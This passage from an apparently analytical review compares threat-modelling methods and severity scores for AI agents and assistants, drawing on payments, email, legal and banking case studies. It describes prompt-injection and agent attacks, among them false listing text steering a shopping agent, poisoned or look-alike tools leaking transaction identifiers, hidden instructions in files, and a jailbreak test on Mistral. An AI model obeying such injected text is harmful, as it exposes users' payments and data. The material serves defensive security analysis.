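The team assigned each threat to a MAESTRO layer using the rules from the accounts-payable example, so false product-listing text that steers the model goes in layer 1, and an altered tool description goes in layer 7, 3 or 2.

A part of the system can belong to several layers, and to more of them if a language model runs it. The service that releases payment credentials belongs to layers 4 and 6 if it is ordinary software. If a language model runs it, layers 1, 2, 3 and 7 also apply. A company that replaces a fixed approval script with an AI agent should therefore check those four extra layers for threats, even if the approval screen looks the same.

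Clear rules should make the labels in the catalogue more consistent than the layer assignments in the earlier case reports, but they don't show how the team found the threats. The team could have found them by using the phases, the deployment types or the lists of attackers and access rights, and the study doesn't separate the contributions of these from that of the layers. The team grouped the threats in the finished catalogue by what the attacker corrupts, not by layer.

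The layers also show little about how the demonstrated attacks spread. The camera attack combines three threats, two in layer 1 and one in layer 3. In another attack, a competitor of the merchant offers a tool with nearly the same name as the genuine one. Some of the shopping agent's requests go to the competitor's tool and expose live transaction identifiers, which the competitor uses to call functions reserved for the service that releases payment credentials. This attack passes from one company's role to another's, but both of its threats are in layer 3, so an analyst who looked only for paths between layers could miss it. A data flow diagram with trust boundaries between the companies would give the analyst a reason to check where the attack crosses them.

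### The comparison with STRIDE-GPT

STRIDE-GPT is a public tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a system description. The team ran it with GPT-5.3, once for each of the five deployments. The descriptions covered the protocol's roles, signed records, phases and security properties, but left out MAESTRO's terms and the threats in the catalogue.

The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. Another model, GPT-5.5, then searched them for each of the 48 catalogue threats. For a full match, the scenarios had to cover the affected part, the failure, its effect on security and the relevant features of the deployment. A partial match covered the core failure and its effect but missed or generalised at least one detail specific to the protocol. The researchers checked the proposed matches by hand and changed one from full to partial.

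| Family of threats | What the attacker corrupts | Full match | Partial match | No match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The text and data from which the agent prepares a mandate | 4 | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| Authority spoofing | The link between a signature and the right signer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 89% |
| Supply chain and trust roots | Software, tools and directories that the system trusts | 5 | 4 | 4 | 69% |
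| State binding | The link between what the user approved and what happens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Accountability | The record of who did what | 2 | 1 | 4 | 43% |
| **Total** | | **19** | **13** | **16** | **66.7%** |

All 124 STRIDE-GPT scenarios matched entries in the catalogue, so the tool added no new threats. Two outside annotators, each with five years' security experience, reviewed the 16 unmatched threats. After settling one disagreement, they judged all 16 valid and distinct from the matched ones.

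On these figures, the MAESTRO catalogue contains every threat STRIDE-GPT found and 50% more. But both methods are scored against the catalogue, so it automatically gets 48 out of 48. A real threat missing from both lists would not lower either score. The comparison could have exposed a gap in the catalogue only if STRIDE-GPT had produced a scenario that matched nothing in it.

The two sides also involved very different amounts of work. The researchers studied the protocol closely enough to build working attacks on it, while STRIDE-GPT ran once on each of five descriptions. The team excluded the Cloud Security Alliance's automated MAESTRO tool because it shares the catalogue's framework and so wouldn't be an independent baseline. That is a sound reason if the aim is to check the catalogue, but comparing the tool with STRIDE-GPT would have been a more informative test of the layers, because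 the effort on each side would have been similar. ASTRIDE, the extended version of STRIDE, would also have been a good comparison, but the team found no public version they could run.

One run per deployment doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. A language model can easily find a threat on its second attempt that it missed on its first, so repeated runs would probably have matched more of the catalogue.

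The researchers checked the language model judge's full and partial matches, but not its 16 verdicts of "no match", so any match it missed would make STRIDE-GPT look worse than it was. Annotators assessed those threats only to decide whether they were valid and distinct from the matched ones in the catalogue. Other choices favoured STRIDE-GPT. The researchers acknowledge that giving it the same phases and security properties they had used may have raised the agreement. The score also includes partial matches, and counting only full matches would reduce it to 40%.

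The pattern of misses isn't clear evidence for layers either. STRIDE-GPT did best on authority spoofing, as expected, since spoofing is a STRIDE category. But it did worst on accountability, even though STRIDE also covers repudiation. Some accountability threats depend on details of the payments business, such as a mandate that names the marketplace but not the seller who set the terms. Familiarity with the protocol may have helped the researchers more than the layers did.

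The comparison does show that one quick pass with an automated STRIDE tool isn't enough for a complicated agent system, and the same is true of enterprise assistants. This would hold even if the researchers had written their catalogue without layers.

### AIVSS, a severity score for AI agents

The team ranked its threats with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), of which Huang is a lead author. In version 0.5, which the study used, OWASP averages the CVSS base score with a second score for the agent's own characteristics:

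AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The agentic score is the sum of ten factors: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context, and opacity. Each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The threat multiplier is 0.97 for a demonstrated attack that isn't known to be in use.

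For false text that steers the shopping agent before a mandate is signed, the team's CVSS score was 8.3 and its agentic score was 6.5. The combined score is (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which is just inside the High band, as is the CVSS score alone.

Averaging can understate the severity of more conventional flaws. An attacker who reuses a signed mandate can cause a payment the user never approved, and the team gave this attack a CVSS score of 8.9. With a single shopping agent, the agentic score is only 4.0, so the AIVSS score falls to 6.3, or Medium. The score falls because the attack makes little use of the agent's special abilities, even though that doesn't reduce the harm.

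OWASP removed this effect in version 0.8, where the CVSS score is a minimum and the agentic factors can only add to it, before any reduction for controls:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The mitigation factor is 1 for a system without effective controls and 0.67 for one with strong, tested controls. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the release to March 19, 2026, about five months before the payments study. Applying the new formula to the study's ratings, assuming no controls, gives very different results.

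| Threat | CVSS | Sum of factors | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text steers the shopping agent | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a mandate, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a mandate, several agents at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

The figures for version 0.8 are approximate because that version replaces the planning factor with one for reliance on natural language. If the other ratings stay the same, all three threats are Critical whatever score the new factor receives. The study's list of eight high-risk threats therefore depends partly on the version it used, so a company should record the version beside any AIVSS score.

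The newer guide also warns that the scores only rank threats, so nobody should average them or read much into differences within a band. It gives useful advice for enterprise assistants on large uplifts, where a minor flaw scores highly mainly because of what the agent can do. In those cases, the company should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on the flaw.

The rubric for autonomy is less convincing. An assistant scores 0 if a human always approves its actions. The accounts-payable assistant would score 0, even though the clerk's approval did not stop the false invoice.

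### Eight raters and 25 threats

A single researcher had assigned the original scores, so the team asked eight people from universities and industry to score a sample of 25 threats. Everyone rated the same five threats plus one of two batches of ten, for 120 ratings in all. The raters filled in the eleven CVSS metrics and the ten agentic factors after practising on two examples. The team then calculated the scores so that raters' arithmetic mistakes couldn't affect the result.

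In 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%), the score fell in the same severity band as the original. This agreement is reassuring for a method that relies on judgement, but it probably overstates how precisely people can score a threat. The Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can differ by up to 2.9 points and still agree on the band. The averaging in version 0.5 also pulls scores towards the middle, so even a threat with the maximum CVSS score needs at least 8.5 out of 10 on the agentic factors to be rated Critical.

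When most ratings fall in one band, people can agree often without distinguishing well between threats. The team used two statistics that correct for chance agreement in different ways. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.98 out of 1. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The team had set a benchmark of 0.61 for the lower end of AC2's interval, and the result was well above it. Alpha's interval extends below 0.61, so the sample is too small to rule out fairly modest agreement on that measure.

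Agreement on severity doesn't show whether the catalogue is complete. The raters saw only threats that the researchers had already found, so all eight could have agreed on every score even if the catalogue lacked an important threat.

The exercise doesn't test the layers either, since AIVSS doesn't use them. Asking the same eight people to assign each threat to a layer would have taken little extra time. It would also have shown whether the study's rules prevent the inconsistencies in other MAESTRO analyses.

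### The scanner test

The team also built a scanner that checks an implementation of the protocol for threats in the catalogue. It runs three kinds of check, which the study calls layers, but these are unrelated to MAESTRO's layers. The first applies fixed rules to the code and settings. The second uses a language model to compare what the different roles expect, for example whether the merchant and the payment service agree on the fields of a mandate. The third uses model-driven checks to attack a test copy of the system.

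The researchers tested the scanner on their own test system, which contained 18 cases of catalogue threats across four deployments. They ran each combination of checks five times. With all the checks switched on, the scanner found 14 of the 18 cases. Each kind of check found at least one threat that the other two missed.

The scanner missed four of the nine cases in the semantic manipulation family and found all nine of the others. The misses included poisoned tool descriptions and a case in which several agents take steps that are each acceptable but together exceed what the user wanted. False text steering the shopping agent was present in three deployments. The simulated attacks never detected it, while the other checks caught it in two of the three.

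Threats that work by influencing how the model reads text were the hardest for the scanner to find. With so few cases, this pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason for caution for companies that hope to automate this work for an embedded assistant. The test also measured only how many known threats the scanner detected, not how often it would raise false alarms on a sound system.

### A test on deliberately vulnerable applications

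Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) pointed out in *ThreMoLIA* that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. They proposed a tool of the same name that uses a language model to write threat models for software that contains language models. The tool retrieves relevant passages from design documents, earlier threat models and catalogues such as STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications. It then checks the quality of its own output.

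In May 2026, the same researchers and colleagues from the telecommunications company Ericsson tested the tool on two programs with known flaws (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). Developers had made both programs insecure on purpose so that people could practise finding flaws. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had seven known vulnerabilities in the test. VulnBank, a banking application, had 63, ten of them in an AI customer-support assistant. Because of that assistant, VulnBank is the closest system in any of these comparisons to an assistant embedded in business software.

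The layered model was compared with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, a widely used program that applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram. Neither was given the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in a method's output described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Tool and information supplied | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
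| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, one addition from the project's documentation | not needed | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, two additions | not needed | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, the last two outputs merged | not needed | 58 |

In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (92.9%), compared with 39 (55.7%) for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool did well on flaws in session management and in code that runs in the browser, but missed all ten AI flaws, all of which the best versions of ThreMoLIA found.

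The headline figures make the difference between the tools look larger than it is. The merged result uses project documents that Microsoft's tool didn't have and combines two sets of output. Without the extra documents, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws (75.7%), which is a fairer comparison and still clearly more than Microsoft's tool covered.

False positives are the larger gap. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and they rely on the tool's own checks to remove invented threats. Their argument has some merit, because a threat model should cover more than existing bugs. But when wrong or irrelevant threats don't lower the score, a longer list is more likely to score well. A security team has to read every entry, and may miss an important one among hundreds.

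The researchers also built one of the two tools being compared. Deciding whether a broadly worded threat covers a particular flaw takes judgement, and the paper doesn't describe hiding from the expert which tool had produced each threat. These public applications may also have been in the training data for GPT-5, the model behind ThreMoLIA. The researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk, but GPT-5 might still recognise their designs.

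ThreMoLIA doesn't divide a system into layers, so its success isn't evidence for MAESTRO. The result on the ten AI flaws suggests that a tool needs specific knowledge of AI threats, which it can get from an ordinary list. But that knowledge doesn't fully explain ThreMoLIA's lead. In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA found 26 more flaws than Microsoft's tool, and 16 of those were conventional, such as a flaw in AzureGoat that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The language model's broader knowledge and the extra documents probably helped too.

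The test also supports the earlier doubt about running STRIDE-GPT only once. ThreMoLIA's two outputs with extra documentation covered 54 and 52 flaws separately but 58 together, because each included some that the other did not.

### How far automated tools fall short of experts

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the result of the payments study. The 2026 journal version lists Van Landuyt as first author. The researchers used six tools based on language models to collect 56 threat models for two systems that identify people by biometric features. They compared the output with four reference sets representing the work of human novices and experts, using software that matched descriptions by how similar they were in meaning.

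The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats experts identified. If this also holds for payments, an expert catalogue would contain many threats that an automated tool misses, whichever framework the experts had used. The 16 unmatched threats are about what one would expect if layers gave no benefit.

Mollaeefar and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt and the underlying model's ability contributed about equally to the differences between tools. Models have improved quickly since, so the gap between tools and experts may now be smaller. The finding still matters for comparing frameworks, because if one tool uses MAESTRO with a newer model and another uses STRIDE with an older one, the difference in their results could come entirely from the models.

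Expert lists are also an imperfect benchmark. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a test in which three models applied STRIDE to 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work, but it included plausible threats that weren't on the reference list. A scoring method that counts every unlisted threat as an error would penalize a tool for finding threats the experts had overlooked.

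### An experiment that would isolate the layers

MAESTRO combines a list of AI threats, a division into layers, and a step for tracing threats from one part to another, each of which could help an analyst. A good experiment would vary these separately. Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups and give them all the same data flow diagrams, system descriptions, STRIDE categories and time.

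| | AI threats in one plain list | The same threats sorted into seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions for tracing paths | Group A | Group B |
| Instructions to trace paths from untrusted text to possible harm | Group C | Group D |

Groups B and D use layers, while A and C have the same threat knowledge without them. Any consistent difference would come from the layers. A fifth group with STRIDE alone would show how much the list of AI threats contributes, which is mostly what the ThreMoLIA test examines.

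The systems should be assistants in email, customer records or payments software, with flaws planted in them. Some flaws should affect a single part, such as a connector that can delete records but doesn't need to. Others should run through several parts, like the false invoice. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a collection of 100 cloud architectures with threat models written by experts, shows that researchers can assemble reference material at scale. An experiment on layers would need fewer systems than that, but more varied ones than the two in the ThreMoLIA test.

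Participants will also find real threats that nobody planted. The researchers should pool the threats from all groups, so that no single group's list becomes the standard, and remove any signs of which method produced each threat. Independent experts would then decide which threats are valid. A team's score would include the share of valid threats it found and the number of false ones it reported.

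*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) offers a design that an experiment on layered models could follow. It is a registered report, so reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect the main data. The researchers plan to vary whether participants receive data flow diagrams and advice from a language model when they judge possible threats. In a pilot with 41 people, the groups that received a model's advice accepted more false threats, and everyone in them used the first advice the model gave. About half the participants were new to secure design, so experienced analysts might behave differently. Even so, an experiment on layers should give all groups the same AI help or none.

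The test would need more people than that pilot. Suppose analysts without layers find an average of 60% of the planted flaws, layers raise this to 70%, and individual scores typically vary by about 15 percentage points around the average. Researchers would need about 36 people with layers and 36 without, or 18 in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller benefit would require many more people. Automated tools would be easier to test because researchers could run the same model dozens of times with each set of instructions, but the results might not apply to human teams.

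Layers would be worth the effort if groups B and D found more of the planted flaws than A and C without reporting more false threats. MAESTRO's supporters should expect the largest gain in group D, on the flaws that run through several parts of the system. If group C found as many of those flaws as group D, teams could get the same benefit by tracing untrusted text through an ordinary data flow diagram.

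## Studies with developers: effort, usefulness and adoption

Whether a method is worth using also depends on how long it takes, whether ordinary developers can manage it and whether anyone acts on the results. Nobody appears to have timed developers using MAESTRO or surveyed its users. The closest evidence is a study of three other methods applied to a system much like an embedded assistant. Research on STRIDE also helps estimate the effort a layered analysis takes, because both methods rely on a data flow diagram.

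### Three methods on one email system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues studied a smaller company's software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The study comes from Hamburg University of Technology and the firm CREATUM. The software runs on Microsoft Power Platform, a set of tools for automating office work, and uses language models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Like the accounts-payable assistant, it combines text from outsiders with company records, but it processes the emails automatically, without waiting for an employee's request.

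The system's data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. According to the paper, 3 of the processes use a language model, but the analysis covers 4: processing PDF files, processing validated emails, preparing customer records and writing the reports.

To choose the methods, the researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025. They accepted only work from established software engineering or security venues, which would have ruled out MAESTRO because Huang published it on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. They picked three methods from eight suitable papers:

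- AIaaS, or "AI as a service", which Ericsson researchers wrote for AI services in future 6G mobile networks and described in *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024). It sorts a system's assets into data, models, environments and processes, and lists STRIDE threats and countermeasures for each group.
- ADMIn, or "Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input", which Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, tried on two real programs. The analyst looks for known attacks on the training data, the model and its inputs.
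- ThreatFinderAI, a web tool by von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. The user draws the system with symbols for AI parts, such as prompts and pretrained models, and the tool looks up threats to them in existing catalogues.

The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications.

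| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
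| Improper output handling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

AIaaS found three of the nine risks that apply to this system, and the other two methods found four each. All three methods missed excessive agency, which OWASP has since moved up to third place.

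AIaaS's failure to find prompt injection is partly a matter of naming, though it looks like the worst result because anyone can email this system. AIaaS includes "evasion" attacks, in which an attacker manipulates the input to change the model's behaviour, and a hidden instruction in a PDF arguably fits that description. The researchers counted only clear matches. Huang's original MAESTRO lists don't name prompt injection either, so they might have failed the same test. The name still matters in practice, because a developer who reads "evasion" may not think of a hidden line in an email.

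The scope of the analysis may explain some of the other gaps. The researchers examined only the four processes and the data flowing into and out of them. Improper output handling occurs in the software that receives the model's output, such as a dashboard, and most of that software was outside the analysis. The scope is a less likely explanation for the gap in supply chain risks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has symbols or a threat list for external AI components such as machine-learning libraries and container images.

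The table is also weak evidence of how secure the system is. A method gets credit for a risk if it identifies any related threat, and nobody attacked the system to see which threats were real. The researchers did not count irrelevant threats or report how long each method took.

### What seven developers thought of the results

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the methods, the threats and the comparison with OWASP's list. They rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including whether it found important threats, whether it suggested clear countermeasures and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own tool, scored highest on all seven.

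The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team on its own wouldn't have noticed leaks through cloud interfaces. Even a basic list of AI threats seems to have been useful to this team, which already runs a language model on customers' emails.

The developers rated AIaaS above ADMIn for finding important threats, although only ADMIn had found prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because it concentrates on attacks on models, while this company rents its models, and because AIaaS describes threats in more detail. If so, the ratings partly measure how well each method's output read in the report. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people, such as employees relying too heavily on the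 model's output.

To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted templates or checklists, a short training session, clear ownership of each problem and a link to their ticketing system. None of them had applied a method, so their ratings of effort are guesses. They had also read in the report which methods covered more of OWASP's list, and this may have influenced the scores.

### Which findings carry over to MAESTRO

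The developers' requests are the findings most likely to apply to MAESTRO, because they concern a team's daily work rather than a particular method. The public playbook already meets one of these requests, because its *Templates* page has a form for recording a threat. The form has fields for the MAESTRO layers, the affected components, what the attacker needs, severity, likelihood and planned countermeasures. A team could copy it into its ticketing system.

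The preference for a tool may carry over too, but ThreatFinderAI also contains more detailed information about AI threats than ADMIn, so the developers may have liked the content as much as the automation.

The gaps in coverage don't apply as clearly to MAESTRO. Huang names supply chain attacks, so a team using it would at least have a reason to look for them. Excessive agency is a more likely gap, because his lists barely cover assistants with too many permissions.

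STPA, a technique from safety engineering that looks for ways a system's own control actions can lead to harm, may help with that gap. In *Beyond STRIDE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined it with seven other methods of analysis. They report that STPA found cases, missed by STRIDE, in which AI agents cause harm through fully authorised actions. The same weakness in STRIDE made the purchase of a ticket to the wrong San Jose hard to find. However, their short paper describes the STPA result in one sentence and doesn't say how long the extra analysis took.

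### Starting from assets instead of layers

ThreatFinderAI has been through a more direct test than the Hamburg survey, because people outside the research team used it. A user of the tool works through seven steps:

1. Choose the business purpose, the most important asset and the security property that matters most for it.
2. Draw the system.
3. Let the tool list the assets in the drawing.
4. Let the tool look up threats to those assets.
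5. Keep the relevant threats.
6. Choose controls from the tool's suggestions.
7. Estimate the cost of the remaining risk.

Four experts drew up a threat model by hand for a platform where hospitals and researchers share clinical data and train models, and found 44 threats. Seven people without security training then analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI after watching a video tutorial.

Four of the seven participants found every relevant threat on the experts' list. Two were data scientists, one had a degree in software systems and one was a pharmacist who knew little about AI. The pharmacist's result is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect, because the tool's own catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who accepted the whole catalogue would have found all 44, plus 52 that the experts hadn't listed. Von der Assen and colleagues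 acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but don't report how many each participant kept.

The participants also rated the tool with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged 62, a little below the 68 that usability researchers commonly treat as average. Hamburg's developers liked this tool best on paper, but they might have scored it lower if they had used it.

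#### A law firm's assistant

A second test involved a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters from case files and the customer data in its cloud-based CRM system. The researchers, working with a domain expert, chose customer data confidentiality as the main concern. They considered the accuracy of the letters less critical because a legal adviser would check each one.

A cloud specialist then designed the system and analysed it with ThreatFinderAI, which listed six threats to confidentiality. The specialist removed those that arise only during model development, leaving leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output and theft from the CRM system. The suggested controls included removing names before text reaches the model, monitoring the output and having a person review each letter.

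This way of narrowing the list is fast, but it can leave out indirect prompt injection. The specialist set aside the case files, which came from another company's service, because they weren't the firm's own critical data. But hidden instructions in a case file could lead the model to put one customer's details into another customer's letter. A team that asked who could write the text reaching the model would have kept the case files in the analysis.

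The firm also estimated its losses in money. For each risk, it gave a low and a high figure for the cost of one event and for the number of events in ten years. The tool then ran 100,000 simulations. The largest risk was losing customers after a leak, with up to five events at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. The tool calculated an expected loss of about 1.8 million francs.

The paper calls this an annual figure, but it can't be one, since even five events at the highest cost would total 2.5 million francs over the decade. It also looks high for a ten-year total, because the midpoints of the firm's estimates, 2.5 events at 300,000 francs each, give only 750,000. Managers can discuss an amount in francs more easily than a score of 18 out of 27, but here the amount gives a false impression of precision.

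#### A threat model for language-model systems in general

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, also starts from assets. Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources, sorted the attacks in them into 13 classes with 24 variants, and linked each attack to the assets it threatens and to possible controls. Practitioners can look these up on an interactive web page.

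To validate the threat model, Karagjaur checked whether its seven system assets, such as the input interface, the model and the hardware, exist in Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download. Each asset scored 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

completeness = sum of the scores ÷ number of assets = 6.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.93

This formula shows that the assets in the threat model are real, but not that the threat model includes everything in the real system. A threat model with a single asset called "computer" would score a perfect 1. For an enterprise assistant, the company should start from its own list of connectors, indexes, memories and logs and check that each one appears in the threat model.

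The half point was for the training system, because Mistral documents how to adjust the finished model but not how it trained the original. Karagjaur concludes that threats to the training system don't apply. A company that rents a model should assume they do, because it can't rule them out without that documentation.

Karagjaur also tested Mistral's service with jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. He chose 100 at random and excluded 27 that needed images. Of the remaining 73, 57 (78%) produced harmful output, and 51 (70%) did so with Mistral's optional safety instructions switched on. The test confirms that one of the 24 threats is real, but it doesn't show that the threat model helps anyone find threats, because jailbreaks had been well known for years and no outside user tried the threat model.

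### How long an analysis takes

The best measurements of effort come from studies of STRIDE. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen followed 57 master's students over three years as they analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each. The average team correctly identified 21 threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39.

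Later studies recorded faster work. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that checked each element of the diagram with teams that checked each interaction. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) observed one team of car industry professionals using STRIDE and another using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards a shorter list of threats.

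| Study | Method | Hours per team | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | STRIDE | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | STRIDE on a larger diagram | 73.8 | 0.5 |
| *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* | STRIDE by element | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* | STRIDE by interaction | 1.9 | 3.6 |
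| *Finding Security Threats That Matter* | STRIDE | About 4 | 3.0 |
| *Finding Security Threats That Matter* | eSTRIDE | About 5 | 2.6 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of a correct threat differed. In the student study, for example, the rate of 1.8 excludes the time spent writing up the threats, and including it halves the rate to 0.9. The professionals using STRIDE wrote down 27 threats, but the researchers counted only 12 as correct because the other 15 lacked enough detail to judge. Even so, a team that works from a diagram can reasonably expect to find a few correct threats per hour.

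By that standard, the quick version of the MAESTRO playbook is very optimistic in allowing half an hour to find 10 to 15 threats. Ready-made lists of threats can't explain the whole difference, since the students had lists too. A team can copy 15 entries from a catalogue in half an hour, but it probably can't work out how each one applies to its own assistant.

A full analysis may take much longer than a company expects. The Hamburg system's diagram has 46 elements, close to the average of about 47 in the third year of the student study, when the teams needed nearly 74 hours each. Experienced analysts should be faster, and a company can concentrate on the parts around the language model, as the Hamburg researchers did. MAESTRO adds work because the team must also assign the parts to layers and look for paths between them.

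Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Most students considered the method easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't realise how much they had missed. A team's sense that it has finished is therefore a poor measure of how well it has done.

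### Getting teams to act on the results

Large organisations find it harder to make threat modelling routine than to see its value. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. All 13 thought threat modelling important, which is unsurprising because the Dutch national cybersecurity centre had suggested the contacts and the researchers had asked for people directly involved in the work.

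The specialists report that development teams usually do the analysis once and seldom return to it. Architecture documents are often out of date, so a session may begin with an argument over what the system looks like. Nobody follows up systematically afterwards, and whether a threat gets fixed depends on the priorities of the person in charge of the product. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier case study that identified 21 challenges to adopting threat modelling at a company with five agile projects.

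Several Dutch organisations chose STRIDE because it is easy to explain, yet they still send a security specialist to guide most sessions. MAESTRO, with its seven layers and fifty threats, would need more explanation and probably more of the specialists' time, which was already short. Most interviewees also advised against making threat modelling compulsory, because teams would then do it only to meet the requirement. Interviewees said that a threat model made while choosing a product later prevented a ransomware attack. This example is the most useful for a company that buys its assistant, because before the purchase it can still put security requirements in the contract or choose another vendor.

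Automation could reduce the effort and keep the threat model up to date. Steven Leath and Ken Huang added MAESTRO's layers to TITO ("Threat In and Threat Out"), a free code scanner. According to their article for the Cloud Security Alliance, TITO posts a comment for the developer listing the threats in a proposed change and suggested fixes, and it can block the change if a threat is serious enough.

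If every agent with tools has critical findings, as Leath and Huang say, a rule that blocks any code with a critical threat would stop all work on such an agent until somebody dealt with the existing threats. A company can avoid this by setting TITO to block only code that introduces new threats.

Leath and Huang, who made TITO, report that teams using it this way start adding permission checks and validation earlier. They call the change measurable but give no measurements, and they don't say how many teams were involved, how many warnings were false or how often developers overrode a block. Their account is useful for understanding how the scanner works, but it is weak evidence that the scanner changes developers' behaviour.

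TITO would come close to the ticketing link that the Hamburg developers wanted, since its findings appear where developers already work. But one of the Dutch specialists worried that a tool might automatically open ten thousand tickets. That worry is understandable, since TITO suggested 204 countermeasures for a single agent. A company should probably let such a tool comment on proposed changes and have a person decide which threats become tickets.

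MAESTRO is far from being as widely used as STRIDE. Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* summarises a report by the community group Threat Modeling Connect, with contributions from more than 60 organisations. In that report, 88% of respondents said STRIDE was part of their company's approach. According to IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, the report also found that most companies combine STRIDE with elements of at least three other methods. Companies could therefore add MAESTRO to the methods they already use. The report also found that 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management, so many managers may never learn which risks remain.

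ThreatModeler's *From Prompt to Proof* (2026) reports another vendor survey, with 250 respondents. Only 32% trusted AI-assisted threat modelling "a lot" or completely, and only 16.8% did so for regulated or safety-critical software. The vendor sells a product meant to address this lack of trust, and 93.6% of its respondents already used a purchased platform, so they may not be typical. Among respondents whose organisations already used AI for threat modelling with manual or home-built methods, about half said the output needed too much checking. This checking reduces the effort saved by giving a layered analysis to a language model.

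MAESTRO's short record also limits how much researchers study it. Lee and colleagues considered it for their combined method but left it out because it had too few peer-reviewed case studies. Researchers who choose methods this way will keep producing evidence about older ones, even if companies have started using MAESTRO.

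## Attacks on deployed assistants as a check on the models

Attacks on real products can be used to check threat models even if no one has studied MAESTRO. For each attack, one can ask what a layered model would have needed to include for the vendor or a customer to find the flaw first. Since 2025, researchers have described flaws in assistants from Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce in enough detail to try this.

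### EchoLeak

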